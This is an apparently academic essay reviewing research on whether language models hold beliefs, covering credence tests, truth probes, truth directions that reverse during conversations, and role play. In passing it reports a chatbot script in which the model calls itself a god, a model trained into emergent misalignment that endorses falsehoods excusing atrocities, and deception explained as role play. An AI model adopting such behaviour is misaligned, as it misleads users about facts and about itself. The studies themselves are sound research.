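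Friedman and Duede support their argument with a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who criticised their own field for concentrating on neural circuits. It describes research on weakly electric fish, which use electric fields to find objects in the dark. Scientists first studied the fish by applying signals to their whole bodies. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such broad signals were mainly for communication and that prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

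For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the weights and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. They think researchers could do this while largely setting aside whether models have mental states.

Their argument counts against probing by itself, but not against probing as part of a larger experiment. A researcher could separate belief from acceptance by changing the stakes and the evidence one at a time and recording the probe's reading after each change. Observing behaviour in only one setting has the same weakness as probing alone, since a barrister in court acts much as she would if she believed her client.

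### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Keeling and Street judged in 2024 that it was plausible that models had credences but that the evidence was inconclusive. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder reported a behavioural test of the idea, which varied what was at stake while leaving the evidence alone. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Medicine: the model read a patient's age, weight, medical history and similar details from a US health survey, and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
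- Werewolf: the model read part of a game in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves among them, and had to judge whether a particular player was one.
- Social science: the model read the materials for a survey experiment and had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

The models answered 16 separate questions about each case. In three, they judged how likely the claim was, once by giving a number and twice by choosing among five categories. In the other 13, they made a decision. One of these was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 were four decision problems, each worded in three ways. For example, a model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent, told that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person, or offered a bet that wins two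 points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. Someone who cares only about the average result should choose to screen in the first two versions and take the bet in the third whenever her credence is above a third.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with one hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They assumed that the numerical probability the model gave would equal *z* on average. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that the probability *P* of a "yes" depends on *z* as follows:

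ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *α* + *β* ln[*z* / (1 − *z*)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each case has one value of *z* for all 16 questions, and each question has its own *α* and *β* for all cases. Together *α* and *β* set the tipping point, the value of *z* at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and *β* also sets how sharply the probability of "yes" changes around it. If *α* is 1.39 and *β* is 2, the tipping point is at a *z* of one third, and the model would say yes with a probability of 0.2 when *z* is 0.2 and 0.8 when *z* is 0.5.

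The formula has to be this restrictive because a flexible enough formula would let a single number encode any set of answers, just as a long enough number can encode any text. Smolin and Wilder required *β* to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely.

They estimated *α* and *β* from one set of cases and tested the predictions on cases they had held back. In one test they inferred *z* from the three likelihood questions and predicted the 13 decisions, and in another they did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which measures how often the method correctly ranks two cases that got different responses. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' responses. Predictions for weaker models scored much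 lower. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

For the best models, the stated probability alone predicted more than 90 per cent as well as the number inferred from all the other answers. Asking for a probability is therefore a useful way to learn a model's degree of belief without asking 16 questions, at least when the model has no reason to mislead.

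The predictions also transferred to new situations. Smolin and Wilder fitted the method on two of the three ways of presenting a decision and tested it on the third. They did the same with the three domains, then changed both at once. Predictions for the most capable models stayed highly accurate, accounting for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, but those for weaker models became considerably less accurate. Weaker models also tended to require a higher probability to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision worded differently. The strongest models showed little of this effect, although Smolin and Wilder note that caution about bets need not be irrational.

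### How the number changes during reasoning

The hidden number may change while a model thinks. To study this, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason in writing about 30 cases from each domain. Each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, without having to commit to a probability. Smolin and Wilder then asked for a probability five times from the end of each piece, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

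Answers to a case resembled each other more when they followed the same piece of reasoning, and which piece they followed typically accounted for about half of the variation among them. In a larger version with 20 pieces of reasoning per case and all 16 questions, answers that followed one piece usually predicted other answers from that piece better than they predicted answers from a different one. But predictions across pieces still did better than chance, so the model's degree of belief seems to depend partly on its weights and partly on what it has just written. Smolin and Wilder take this as a reason to sometimes distinguish what a model believes from what it believes in a particular conversation.

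### Stable dispositions and responses to reasons

A simple risk calculator could get a perfect score on the main test by computing one number from a patient's details and comparing it with whatever threshold each question implied. It would do equally well if it computed the number from the patient's telephone number, because concordance compares a model's answers with one another and not with the facts. In the one check that used the facts, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's decisions contained information about the true outcome that *z* had missed, and found very little for highly capable models. But the telephone-number calculator would pass this check too, since its decisions would contain no information about kidney disease.

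High concordance is therefore evidence of a stable and coherent disposition, but not of beliefs that respond to evidence. The decisions do respond to reasons of another kind. The harm of missing a case is a reason to screen a patient, and when the stakes changed, the strongest models changed their decisions by roughly the right amount. They also mostly ignored changes in wording that gave no reason to decide differently. Because one number predicted their decisions at different stakes, it behaves more like a belief than like Bratman's acceptance, which should shift with the stakes. However, the stakes were hypothetical, and real consequences might affect a model differently.

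The branching test comes closer to the question of evidence but doesn't answer it. Different reasoning led to different probabilities for the same patient details. People also reach different conclusions when they think about a problem twice, sometimes because they notice a consideration they had missed. The test shows that written reasoning affects the answer, but not whether good reasoning moves it in the right direction. To find that out, a researcher would have to add a blood test result to a patient's profile and check whether all 16 answers moved accordingly, then add an irrelevant detail and check that they stayed the same.

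An interpretationist has a reason to deny that the calculator has beliefs, because anyone who knows its formula can predict its output just as easily without attributing beliefs to it. Similarly, if a simple formula based on a patient's age and blood pressure predicted a language model's screening decisions as well as *z* did, attributing beliefs to the model would add little in that domain. Such a formula would be much harder to find for a game of Werewolf, where the evidence is a conversation, and a single formula that worked in all three domains would be harder still.

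Someone who thinks that beliefs are inner representations could object that even success in all three domains isn't enough for belief. Suppose a programmer asked a careful doctor all 16 questions about each case and stored her replies in a table. The table's answers would be as coherent as hers, but their coherence would come from her beliefs, and no state in the table would represent how likely a patient was to be ill. An interpretationist could answer that the table would fail on new cases. The objector would reply that a model that succeeds on new cases therefore probably has a state that the table lacks, and that the belief is this state rather than the pattern in the answers.

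An experiment could test for such a state. Smolin and Wilder's prompts asked for reasoning before every answer, so a model might write down an estimate each time and then apply the stated rule to it, but something must still lead it to similar estimates on separate occasions. Researchers could train a probe to read *z* from the activations before the model has written anything, and then steer along the probe's direction. If all 16 answers shifted together, one internal state would probably be producing the pattern. If only the stated probabilities shifted, the pattern would depend on several mechanisms that happen to agree. A defender of representations would then doubt that the model had a single degree of belief, whereas an interpretationist would have learned how the model comes to have one.

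## Whether a model's truth representations follow the premises it is given

In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2025, first posted in 2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tested whether a probe's reading of a claim changes when the text just before it gives a reason to believe the claim, and stays the same when that text is nonsense. They used Llama 2 and OLMo, models from 2023 and 2024 that are far weaker than current ones.

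In one of their examples, the model is given the premise that it is looking at a picture correctly described as "Four children are playing in some water." The hypothesis that follows is that the children are wet. A probe uses the activations at the end of the hypothesis to output a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true). There is no picture, so the premise is the model's only evidence apart from any clues in the wording of the hypothesis.

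Schouten and colleagues compared the reading for a hypothesis on its own with the reading after four kinds of text:

- an affirmed premise, which ends with "is correct"
- a denied premise, which ends with "is incorrect"
- an unrelated premise, such as a description of a different picture
- a scrambled premise, with random letters in place of the real ones, so that "Fog is made of water droplets" becomes "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk".

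Some hypotheses follow from their premise, as "The children are wet" does, and others contradict it, as "The children are dry" would.

The pictures come from the SNLI dataset. A second dataset, EntailmentBank, uses school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in that hemisphere's winter, which together support the answer "December" and contradict "June". The model may be able to answer these questions without the premises.

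### The premise effect and four errors

The premise effect is the reading after an affirmed premise minus the reading for the hypothesis alone. If "The children are wet" gets 0.5 alone and 0.8 after the premise, the premise effect is 0.3. Schouten and colleagues express four errors as multiples of this effect:

- The scrambled-text error is how far a scrambled premise moves the reading, up or down. If gibberish moves it from 0.5 to 0.65, the error is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5.
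- The unrelated-premise error is the same measure for an unrelated premise.
- The same-direction error is how far a denied premise moves the reading in the direction that the affirmed premise moved it. If denying that the children are in the water raises the reading from 0.5 to 0.6, the error is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33. If the denial lowers the reading or leaves it alone, the error is zero.
- The affirm-or-deny error is the gap between the readings after the affirmed and the denied premise. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the error is 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67.

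Schouten and colleagues accept two responses to a denied premise as coherent, and the affirm-or-deny gap is an error under only one of them. Suppose a model knows that December is a winter month in New York, and then reads that this is incorrect. It could go along with the text, as people do with a thought experiment, and become less confident that December has the shortest days, which they call a conditional belief. Or it could rely on its own knowledge and ignore the denial, which they call a marginal belief. A model with conditional beliefs should have a low same-direction error, and one with marginal beliefs should have a low affirm-or-deny error, so no one should expect a model to score low on both.

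### How far the premises moved the readings

The table gives results for Llama2-7b on the science questions. Schouten and colleagues trained one probe on hypotheses alone and another on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. Both probes use logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, and each comes from the layer where it was most accurate.

| | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
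|---|---|---|
| Supported hypotheses, premise affirmed | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Supported hypotheses, premise denied | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| All hypotheses, no premise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicted hypotheses, premise denied | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contradicted hypotheses, premise affirmed | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled-text error | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated-premise error | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Same-direction error | 0.21 | 0.08 |
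| Affirm-or-deny error | 1.36 | 1.16 |

The probe trained without premises gave an average reading of 0.50 before a premise was added, 0.78 when the premise supported the hypothesis, and 0.24 when it contradicted it. This is evidence that the model's truth representations respond to reasons, because the probe wasn't trained to react to premises. But the rise for supported hypotheses may be smaller than it looks, because the 0.50 is an average over all the hypotheses. On these questions the supported answer is also the correct one, so the probe may have rated it above 0.50 before any premise appeared.

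Denying a premise also had roughly the right effect. It removed most of the difference between supported and contradicted hypotheses. Same-direction error was low, so denial seldom moved a reading far in the wrong direction.

Scrambled text moved the first probe's readings about as much as a real premise did, and unrelated premises moved them almost as much. This is the strongest evidence that the state does not respond to reasons, because a state that did should not react to scrambled text. But these two errors measure the size of a shift and not its direction. Real premises raised the readings for supported hypotheses and lowered them for contradicted ones, whereas scrambled text may have moved readings up and down more or less at random. In that case the state would respond to reasons, but with a lot of noise.

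Training the probe with premises present cut the scrambled-text error by half and the unrelated-premise error by about a third. Part of this improvement arises because each error is divided by the premise effect, which was larger for this probe, so its reaction to scrambled text shrank by less than half. The improvement is still real, because the training included only relevant, affirmed premises and so could not have taught the probe to ignore scrambled text.

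The results for the pictures were worse. At its most accurate layer, the probe trained without premises rated supported hypotheses as more likely to be true when the text denied the premise (0.75 on average) than when the text affirmed it (0.67). One such hypothesis was "The children are wet", with the premise that they were playing in the water. Schouten and colleagues suspect that this probe partly picked up on wording, because the phrasing of a hypothesis in SNLI often indicates whether it is a true description. Even the most accurate probe trained with premises gave supported hypotheses 0.77 after a denial, and its same-direction error was 0.63.

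Schouten and colleagues compared OLMo-7B with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the later layers of the fine-tuned version, the readings depended much more on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. They suggest that the tuning made the model more inclined to represent what it reads as true. That is closer to treating the text as testimony, which a model would have to do for a pasted atlas entry to count as evidence. But trusting testimony is a good response to reasons only if the trust depends on how reliable the speaker is. The experiment did not test this, because every premise came from the same unnamed source.

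### Shifting the premise from inside

Schouten and colleagues also changed how Llama2-13b represented the premise, without changing the text. While it processed an affirmed premise, they shifted the model's activations backwards along the truth direction, as though the premise were less true. They then checked whether the reading for the hypothesis changed, without shifting the activations for the hypothesis itself.

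The readings for supported hypotheses fell, by about ten percentage points at most, and those for contradicted hypotheses rose. If falsehood had simply spread from one sentence to the next, both would have fallen. The state that marks the premise as true or false therefore seems to help determine how the model marks the hypothesis, rather than being just a by-product of an inference that happens elsewhere. Evidence of this kind could also distinguish beliefs from Stich's subdoxastic states, which do not combine with other claims in this way.

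The direction accounts for only part of the inference. For one of the probes, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the text lowered the reading for supported hypotheses by nearly thirty points, about three times the largest effect of the shift. A larger shift might have done more, or the model may also use information outside this direction. Truth directions may not all have such a role. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found directions in Llama-3.3-70B that separated true from false across many subjects, and others that worked for only one kind of truth, such as facts about fictional worlds. Steering along the narrow directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general one made its performance slightly worse.

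The shift could also occur without the model inferring the hypothesis from the premise. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that models learn to track truth because true sentences tend to appear near other true sentences. Several falsehoods in a text therefore make another more likely, and false sentences did affect what Llama-3-8B predicted next. In EntailmentBank, the premises are true and the supported answers are right. Making a premise look false might have led the model to treat the whole text as unreliable and so to separate right answers from wrong ones less sharply. That would lower the readings for supported hypotheses and raise them for contradicted ones, as Schouten and colleagues observed. They could test this explanation by shifting an unrelated premise, which should make no difference if the model is inferring the hypothesis from the premise.

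### Whether the fault lies in the model or the probe

Schouten and colleagues accept that the errors could come from the model or from the probes. They used several probing methods to reduce the risk that a flaw in one explained the results. They conclude that the models showed only limited coherence, and that attributing beliefs to models based on current truth probes is "unfaithful", meaning that it misdescribes what happens inside the model.

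Some of the errors come from the probe, since the same gibberish changed one probe's output less than the other's even though both were reading the same model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues more generally that a probe can fail even when a better one could recover the truth from the same activations. It recommends testing probes on cases where the things they might be measuring would give different answers. The science questions are a poor test by this standard, because an affirmed premise always supports the answer that is also true in the real world.

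A probe can also fail because researchers read the wrong layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified negated sentences almost exactly backwards, but in the middle layers they classified them well. Reading the wrong layer can't explain all the errors in the premise experiment, though, since Schouten and colleagues reported the best layers for each probe.

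Other evidence suggests that the problem comes from the model. Schouten and colleagues also compared the probabilities that Llama2-7b itself gave to the words "correct" and "incorrect", without using a probe. Gibberish affected this comparison almost exactly as much as a real premise did, with an error of 0.96, so the model's own verdicts were about as easy to disturb as the first probe's readings. After an affirmed premise, the verdicts were also less accurate than those readings, at 80 per cent compared with 93, so the model's activations contained information that it did not use in its answer.

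In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found with negated sentences to weak models. They trained four kinds of simple probe on plain statements and tested them on negations. The probes failed on all six subjects with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success meant only doing better than chance, but the methods were the same, so the difference must lie in the models. This suggests that a stronger model might also do better with premises, though size alone may not be enough. In Llama2-13b, the most accurate logistic-regression probe trained without premises had a scrambled-text error of 1.80, compared with 1.04 in the smaller model.

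Another uncertainty is that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a sentence is instead of whether it is true, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* cautions. For example, "The children are wet" is a more natural sentence after one about children playing in water, whether or not anyone believes it.

### Evidence from newer models

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, come closest to repeating the experiment on newer models. They tested four models with 3 to 12 billion weights. For each statement, they used one prompt telling the model to support it and another telling the model to refute it. They subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one to get what they call a truth vector, then measured how much the vector's direction changed when they added a passage of text.

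In the two larger models, relevant text usually turned the vector further than irrelevant text did. The effect was strongest when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, such passages turned the vector 22 degrees further than random characters did, and 13 degrees further than passages belonging to other statements. But when the passages were company descriptions from a legal dataset, random characters turned it about 10 degrees further than the relevant text did. In the two smaller models, relevance mainly affected the length of the vector, which measures how far apart the true and false responses are.

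So these models usually distinguish relevant text from noise, which is better than Llama 2's errors with scrambled text would suggest. But an angle shows only that something changed, while the premise effect measures whether a claim became more credible when the passage supported it and less credible when the passage counted against it. Adarsh and colleagues warn that a larger change need not mean that the model made better use of the text.

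Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain facts and found that they could also tell right answers from wrong ones when the answer depended on a passage in the prompt. In a separate test on general exam questions, the researchers put five worked examples before each question. The probes did almost equally well whether all five examples were correct or three were wrong. However, the researchers measured how well the probes ranked right answers above wrong ones, and a false example that raised or lowered every reading by the same amount would not have changed the ranking.

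Even a newer model, like a person, can accept a conclusion because it is plausible, though the premises don't support it. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked models whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. One argument was that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. The conclusion is false but follows from the premises. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61 per cent of valid arguments with a false one.

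Bertolazzi and colleagues found one direction in models' activations for "follows from the premises" and another for "true in the real world", and the two were closely aligned. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.53 and 0.64, compared with about 0.1 between "follows" and an unrelated concept. Steering a model along the direction for real-world truth could change its answer about whether a conclusion followed from the premises. A probe that seems to detect a model drawing a conclusion from a premise may therefore be partly detecting how plausible the conclusion was without the premise.

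Letting the model reason in writing before it answered removed most of the bias. Qwen2.5-32B then recognised 93 per cent of the valid arguments with false conclusions as valid, and plausibility had almost no effect on Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to write out long reasoning. Schouten and colleagues took their readings as soon as the model reached the end of the hypothesis, before it could write anything. The errors they found therefore show how a model handles a premise without written reasoning, and it may do considerably better when it can work through the premise first.

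## Whether truth representations change with evidence or with the role a model plays

A user can change a model's answers by giving it a good argument, or by leading it to speak as someone else, such as a spiritual healer. Only a change due to the argument would be a response to reasons. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a truth direction through whole conversations, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. By the end of some conversations, their probe rated false answers about the topic as true and true answers as false.

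### Opposite day

To find the direction, Lampinen and colleagues used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as though it had already answered, and trained a linear probe for truth on the activations at the answer. The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting that word.

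Then they told Gemma that it was opposite day and to give the opposite of every real answer. The script included two examples, and in one the model agreed that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After the instruction alone, the probe became much worse at separating true answers from false ones on new questions. After the examples, it rated the false answers higher than the true ones. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

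A child who plays opposite day doesn't come to believe that the Earth is larger than the Sun. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe was tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary conversation is nearly always the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, and labelled the answers by whether they were really true. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would do badly on this training data. They used the new probe in their main experiments.

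They summarised its readings with a margin score. If *s* is the probe's raw score for an answer, then

margin = sum over all questions of [*s*(true answer) − *s*(false answer)]

Suppose the probe scores the true answer to a question 3 and the false one −2, so that the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −1 and 1, the question adds −2. A negative total means that the probe scores false answers higher than true ones overall. A conversation that raised or lowered both scores equally would leave the margin unchanged.

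### Consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues tested the new probe on two scripts. In one, taken from a published conversation, a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as centres of energy in the body, and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither script, but the researchers replayed both as if the chatbot's lines were Gemma's own.

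The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, while the margin for questions about the topic went from positive to negative. Gemma's own answers also changed, as the percentages of correct answers show:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness script | After the chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99 | 95 | 95 |
| The model's identity | 90 | 87 | 63 |
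| Consciousness | 86 | 36 | – |
| Chakras | 78 | – | 0 |

Lampinen and colleagues count "no" as the correct answer when someone asks Gemma whether it has subjective experiences. Some philosophers would dispute that, so the chakra results are easier to interpret. The drop on identity questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", also shows that the change was not limited to chakras. But the chatbot in that script had called itself a god, so its identity was arguably part of the topic.

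The readings changed in a similar way when the researchers gave Gemma only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, so the reversal did not depend on replaying another chatbot's words. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version hardly changed. The researchers could repeat only the opposite-day test on another company's model, Qwen3 14B, because Qwen did no better than guessing on the consciousness questions even with no prior conversation.

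Variations on the experiment help to explain the reversals. In one, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few messages, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In another, the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakra script, in which the user told the model it had been undergoing evaluation and asked it to review its replies, and the model criticised them. The readings on chakras then moved a long way back towards the truth, though not far enough to make the margin clearly positive.

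In the remaining variation, a user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one about a civilisation inside the Sun. The readings on related questions barely changed afterwards. A story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious had a larger effect, but still much less than the conversation about consciousness.

Steering also worked differently after a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations just before the answer that predicted whether the answer was "yes". With no earlier conversation, pushing Gemma along this direction made it more likely to say yes to questions about chakras. After the chakra script, the same push made it more likely to say no. The effect on the consciousness questions was much the same before and after. A steering experiment on short prompts may therefore not establish what a direction does in a long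 conversation. This direction was different from the one behind the margin scores, so the result does not show that the original direction affects Gemma's answers.

### Three explanations

The reversals could have at least three explanations, which make different predictions:

- **Gemma changed its mind without good reason.** Its new opinion should then last until something counts against it. It should survive a change of speaker, and Gemma should use it when answering related questions.
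- **Gemma took on a character.** The readings should follow whoever is speaking, and return to normal when the character leaves. Facts on which the character has ordinary opinions should not change.
- **The direction never represented truth.** It might represent which answer fits the conversation so far. Some other direction should then continue to separate true answers from false ones, and researchers should be able to find it by training a probe on conversations like these.

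The argument between two copies of Gemma is hard to explain as a change of mind, because the model would have had to change its mind with every message. The quick recovery at the end of the chakra script also suggests a change of role, since the user offered no evidence about chakras. But the model's criticism of its earlier replies might have led it back to reasons it already had, in which case the recovery could have been a change of mind.

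Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation and take the weak effect of stories to support it, since a storyteller describes characters without speaking as one of them. However, we would also expect stories to have a weak effect on a sensible believer, since a story about people living in the Sun is no evidence that anyone does. The chakra script contained no good evidence either, but it did contain apparent statements by Gemma itself. A model may have no better record of a conversation than its text, so it might reasonably give those statements some weight, just as someone with no memory of yesterday might trust a note in her own handwriting to some degree.

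The opposite-day game shows that a probe can fail in the way the third explanation describes. The researchers corrected for the game with a new probe, but it may have learned to allow for that game alone. They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction without labelled answers, and kept only the runs that were at least 90 per cent accurate on general facts in short prompts. After a long conversation, even these often did worse than guessing on general facts, which Gemma still answered correctly. In those runs, at least, the probe had failed and what Gemma treated as true had not changed. The decisive test would be to train a probe on many conversations in which a model speaks as different characters, and then try it on new ones. If the probe stayed accurate while the model praised chakras, the model would still have been representing which claims were true.

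A direction might also represent what the current speaker takes to be true, rather than simply what is true, and then the role explanation would be right as well. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, warn that role play is hard to test for, because a very good role-player behaves like the character in almost every situation, and an internal state that looks like a belief might be the model's representation of the character's belief. They also complain that researchers use "role play" too loosely to give clear predictions. Researchers might explain the same deceptive behaviour either as an assistant pretending to be someone else or as a switch from one character to another.

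Berger and Dung discuss Chalmers's distinction between playing a character and realising it, which means actually having the character's mental states. If a model stays in character whatever happens, attributing the character's beliefs to the model predicts its behaviour as well as saying that it is pretending. By this standard, Gemma was probably playing the healer, because one exchange undid much of the change. Berger and Dung add that nobody has settled how persistent a character must be before a model counts as realising it.

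### Characters that barely move the readings

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that asking a model to play a historical character does not reverse its truth direction. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen such characters and tested it on false claims that each character would have accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, would have agreed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

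Instructions alone made the model identify itself as the character every time, but its truth readings changed little. Fine-tuning on 300 replies in character raised the readings for the false claims by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. When a user asked whether it was sure, the fine-tuned model stood by these claims 14 per cent of the time, and it often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character.

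A different kind of training had a much larger effect. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a version of Llama trained this way, readings for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. In a wider test, the model stood by 56 per cent of the false statements and used them in further reasoning 82 per cent of the time. It came closer than the imitation Darwin to holding a false belief, although it had been given no evidence for one.

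These results make it harder to explain Gemma's reversal only by the character it was playing. The models and measurements differed, so the two sets of results may not conflict. Another difference that could matter is that the chatbot in the chakra script had already made many claims about chakras, whereas the instructions for Darwin mainly described who he was and how he spoke. The reversal may depend more on what the model has apparently said than on whom it is imitating. Researchers could test this by writing one script in which an ordinary assistant makes the healer's claims and another in which a healer talks only about her garden. Only the healer's script should affect the chakra readings if the character is responsible, and only the assistant's should if the earlier statements are.

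Neither experiment varied the evidence while keeping the character the same. For example, a healer who reads a well-run trial showing that her treatment fails has a reason to doubt the treatment, but she is still a healer. If the readings fell after a good trial but not after a badly designed one, they would be responding to reasons, even if they reflected the character's beliefs.

### Keeping a story separate from the world

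A model that plays a character well has to keep track of the character's opinions without confusing them with facts. It has a similar task when it reads fiction. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B's judgements change during a story. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole. The sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down, and both changes reversed when he rescued them.

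Bigelow and colleagues predicted these ratings with linear probes on activations from the story text alone, before any question about emotions. The typical error was about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering towards one emotion also changed the ratings for others. For example, steering towards sadness increased anger and reduced happiness. The size of these side effects depended partly on how similar the two emotions were in the model's ratings. People's ratings of emotion words show nearly the same pattern of similarities.

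A rescue is a good reason to think a story has become happier, so these judgements seem to respond to reasons. The evidence for this is informal, because Bigelow and colleagues judged for themselves that the changes made sense and did not test whether irrelevant sentences left the ratings unchanged. The judgements also concern the mood of a text, which depends mostly on the text, so a reader can be right that a story is sad without believing that any of it happened.

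Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model separates what someone believes from what is true. One of their very short texts states that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is actually red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked what colour the cup is. Steele and colleagues wanted to know whether models store the two colours in different places.

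Steele and colleagues searched the activations for a small component that controlled the answer about Anna. Copying this component from a text with a different colour changed the answer to that colour. The same component controlled the answer about the real cup. Across three families of models, a component found using one kind of question had about 87 to 95 per cent as much control over answers to the other kind. They call the component a value slot, and conclude that a character's belief and reality share it.

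A second component, at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router, determines which colour the model reports. They copied the router from a text in which someone held a belief about a different object of a different colour, and put it into a question about the cup's real colour. The model then answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never the colour from the other text. So the router had switched the model from reporting the real colour to reporting Anna's belief, without carrying a colour itself. Removing the router from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about the character's belief from 96 per cent to zero. A separate router controlled answers about reality.

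The slot's activations do contain some information about who believes what. In one model, a probe at the colour word perfectly distinguished colours that someone believed from colours that were real, but this information was not in the component that controlled the answer.

The models' answers also depended on what characters could see. In one text, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. The correct answer is that Carol thinks the cup is blue. When Steele and colleagues changed the text so that Carol saw only Ben, the answer switched in about 99 per cent of cases. If the text stated what a character believed, adding a remark about what she could see almost never changed the answer. The models therefore changed the belief they attributed to Carol when her evidence changed, as someone who understood her reasons would.

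This gives the role explanation a possible mechanism. After the chakra script, Gemma might still have stored the ordinary facts about chakras, while questions about them retrieved the healer's view instead. Steele and colleagues studied characters described in a text, and a character the model plays may work differently. Researchers could look for a router in Gemma after the script, replace it with one from an ordinary conversation, and see whether the true answers return.

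### Whose beliefs have to be coherent

Suppose a model writes a dialogue in which a healer claims that chakras can cure an illness, and a sceptic replies that they can't. If both statements express beliefs of the trained model, it believes a contradiction, but if they express the beliefs of two characters, the characters disagree and neither is incoherent. We have to know who holds the beliefs to decide whether the statements break a coherence norm.

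Few philosophers who have studied what users talk to think it is the trained model, though the model is an obvious candidate. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the model: it is an abstract function, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity he calls a thread, which is tied to the memory of a single conversation.

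Goldstein and Lederman reached a similar view in 2025, starting from interpretationism. No single set of beliefs predicts what a model will do in every conversation, but a separate set for each conversation may predict its behavior well. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein suggests that much talk of role play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model.

Chalmers holds that the same thread continues if a company switches to another model partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin, who also take seriously the view that each conversation has its own mind, reply that the new model receives only the words and has to compute its own activations from them. For example, when Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began. A different model that took over in the middle of the line might instead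 represent "habit" as the last word. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then has two minds, one after the other.

They add two views on which beliefs belong to characters. A character might exist only within one conversation, so a model that starts as an assistant and ends as a god has been two believers. Or a character might be a set of mechanisms in the model that becomes active in many conversations, so every conversation with the usual assistant involves the same believer. The table applies these views to the same pair of answers, "Chakras can cure illness" and "Chakras can't cure illness", assuming that each sincerely states a belief.

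| Who holds the beliefs | Healer and sceptic in one conversation | Usual assistant in two conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| One conversation | Contradiction | Disagreement |
| A character within one conversation | Disagreement | Disagreement |
| A character across conversations | Disagreement | Contradiction |

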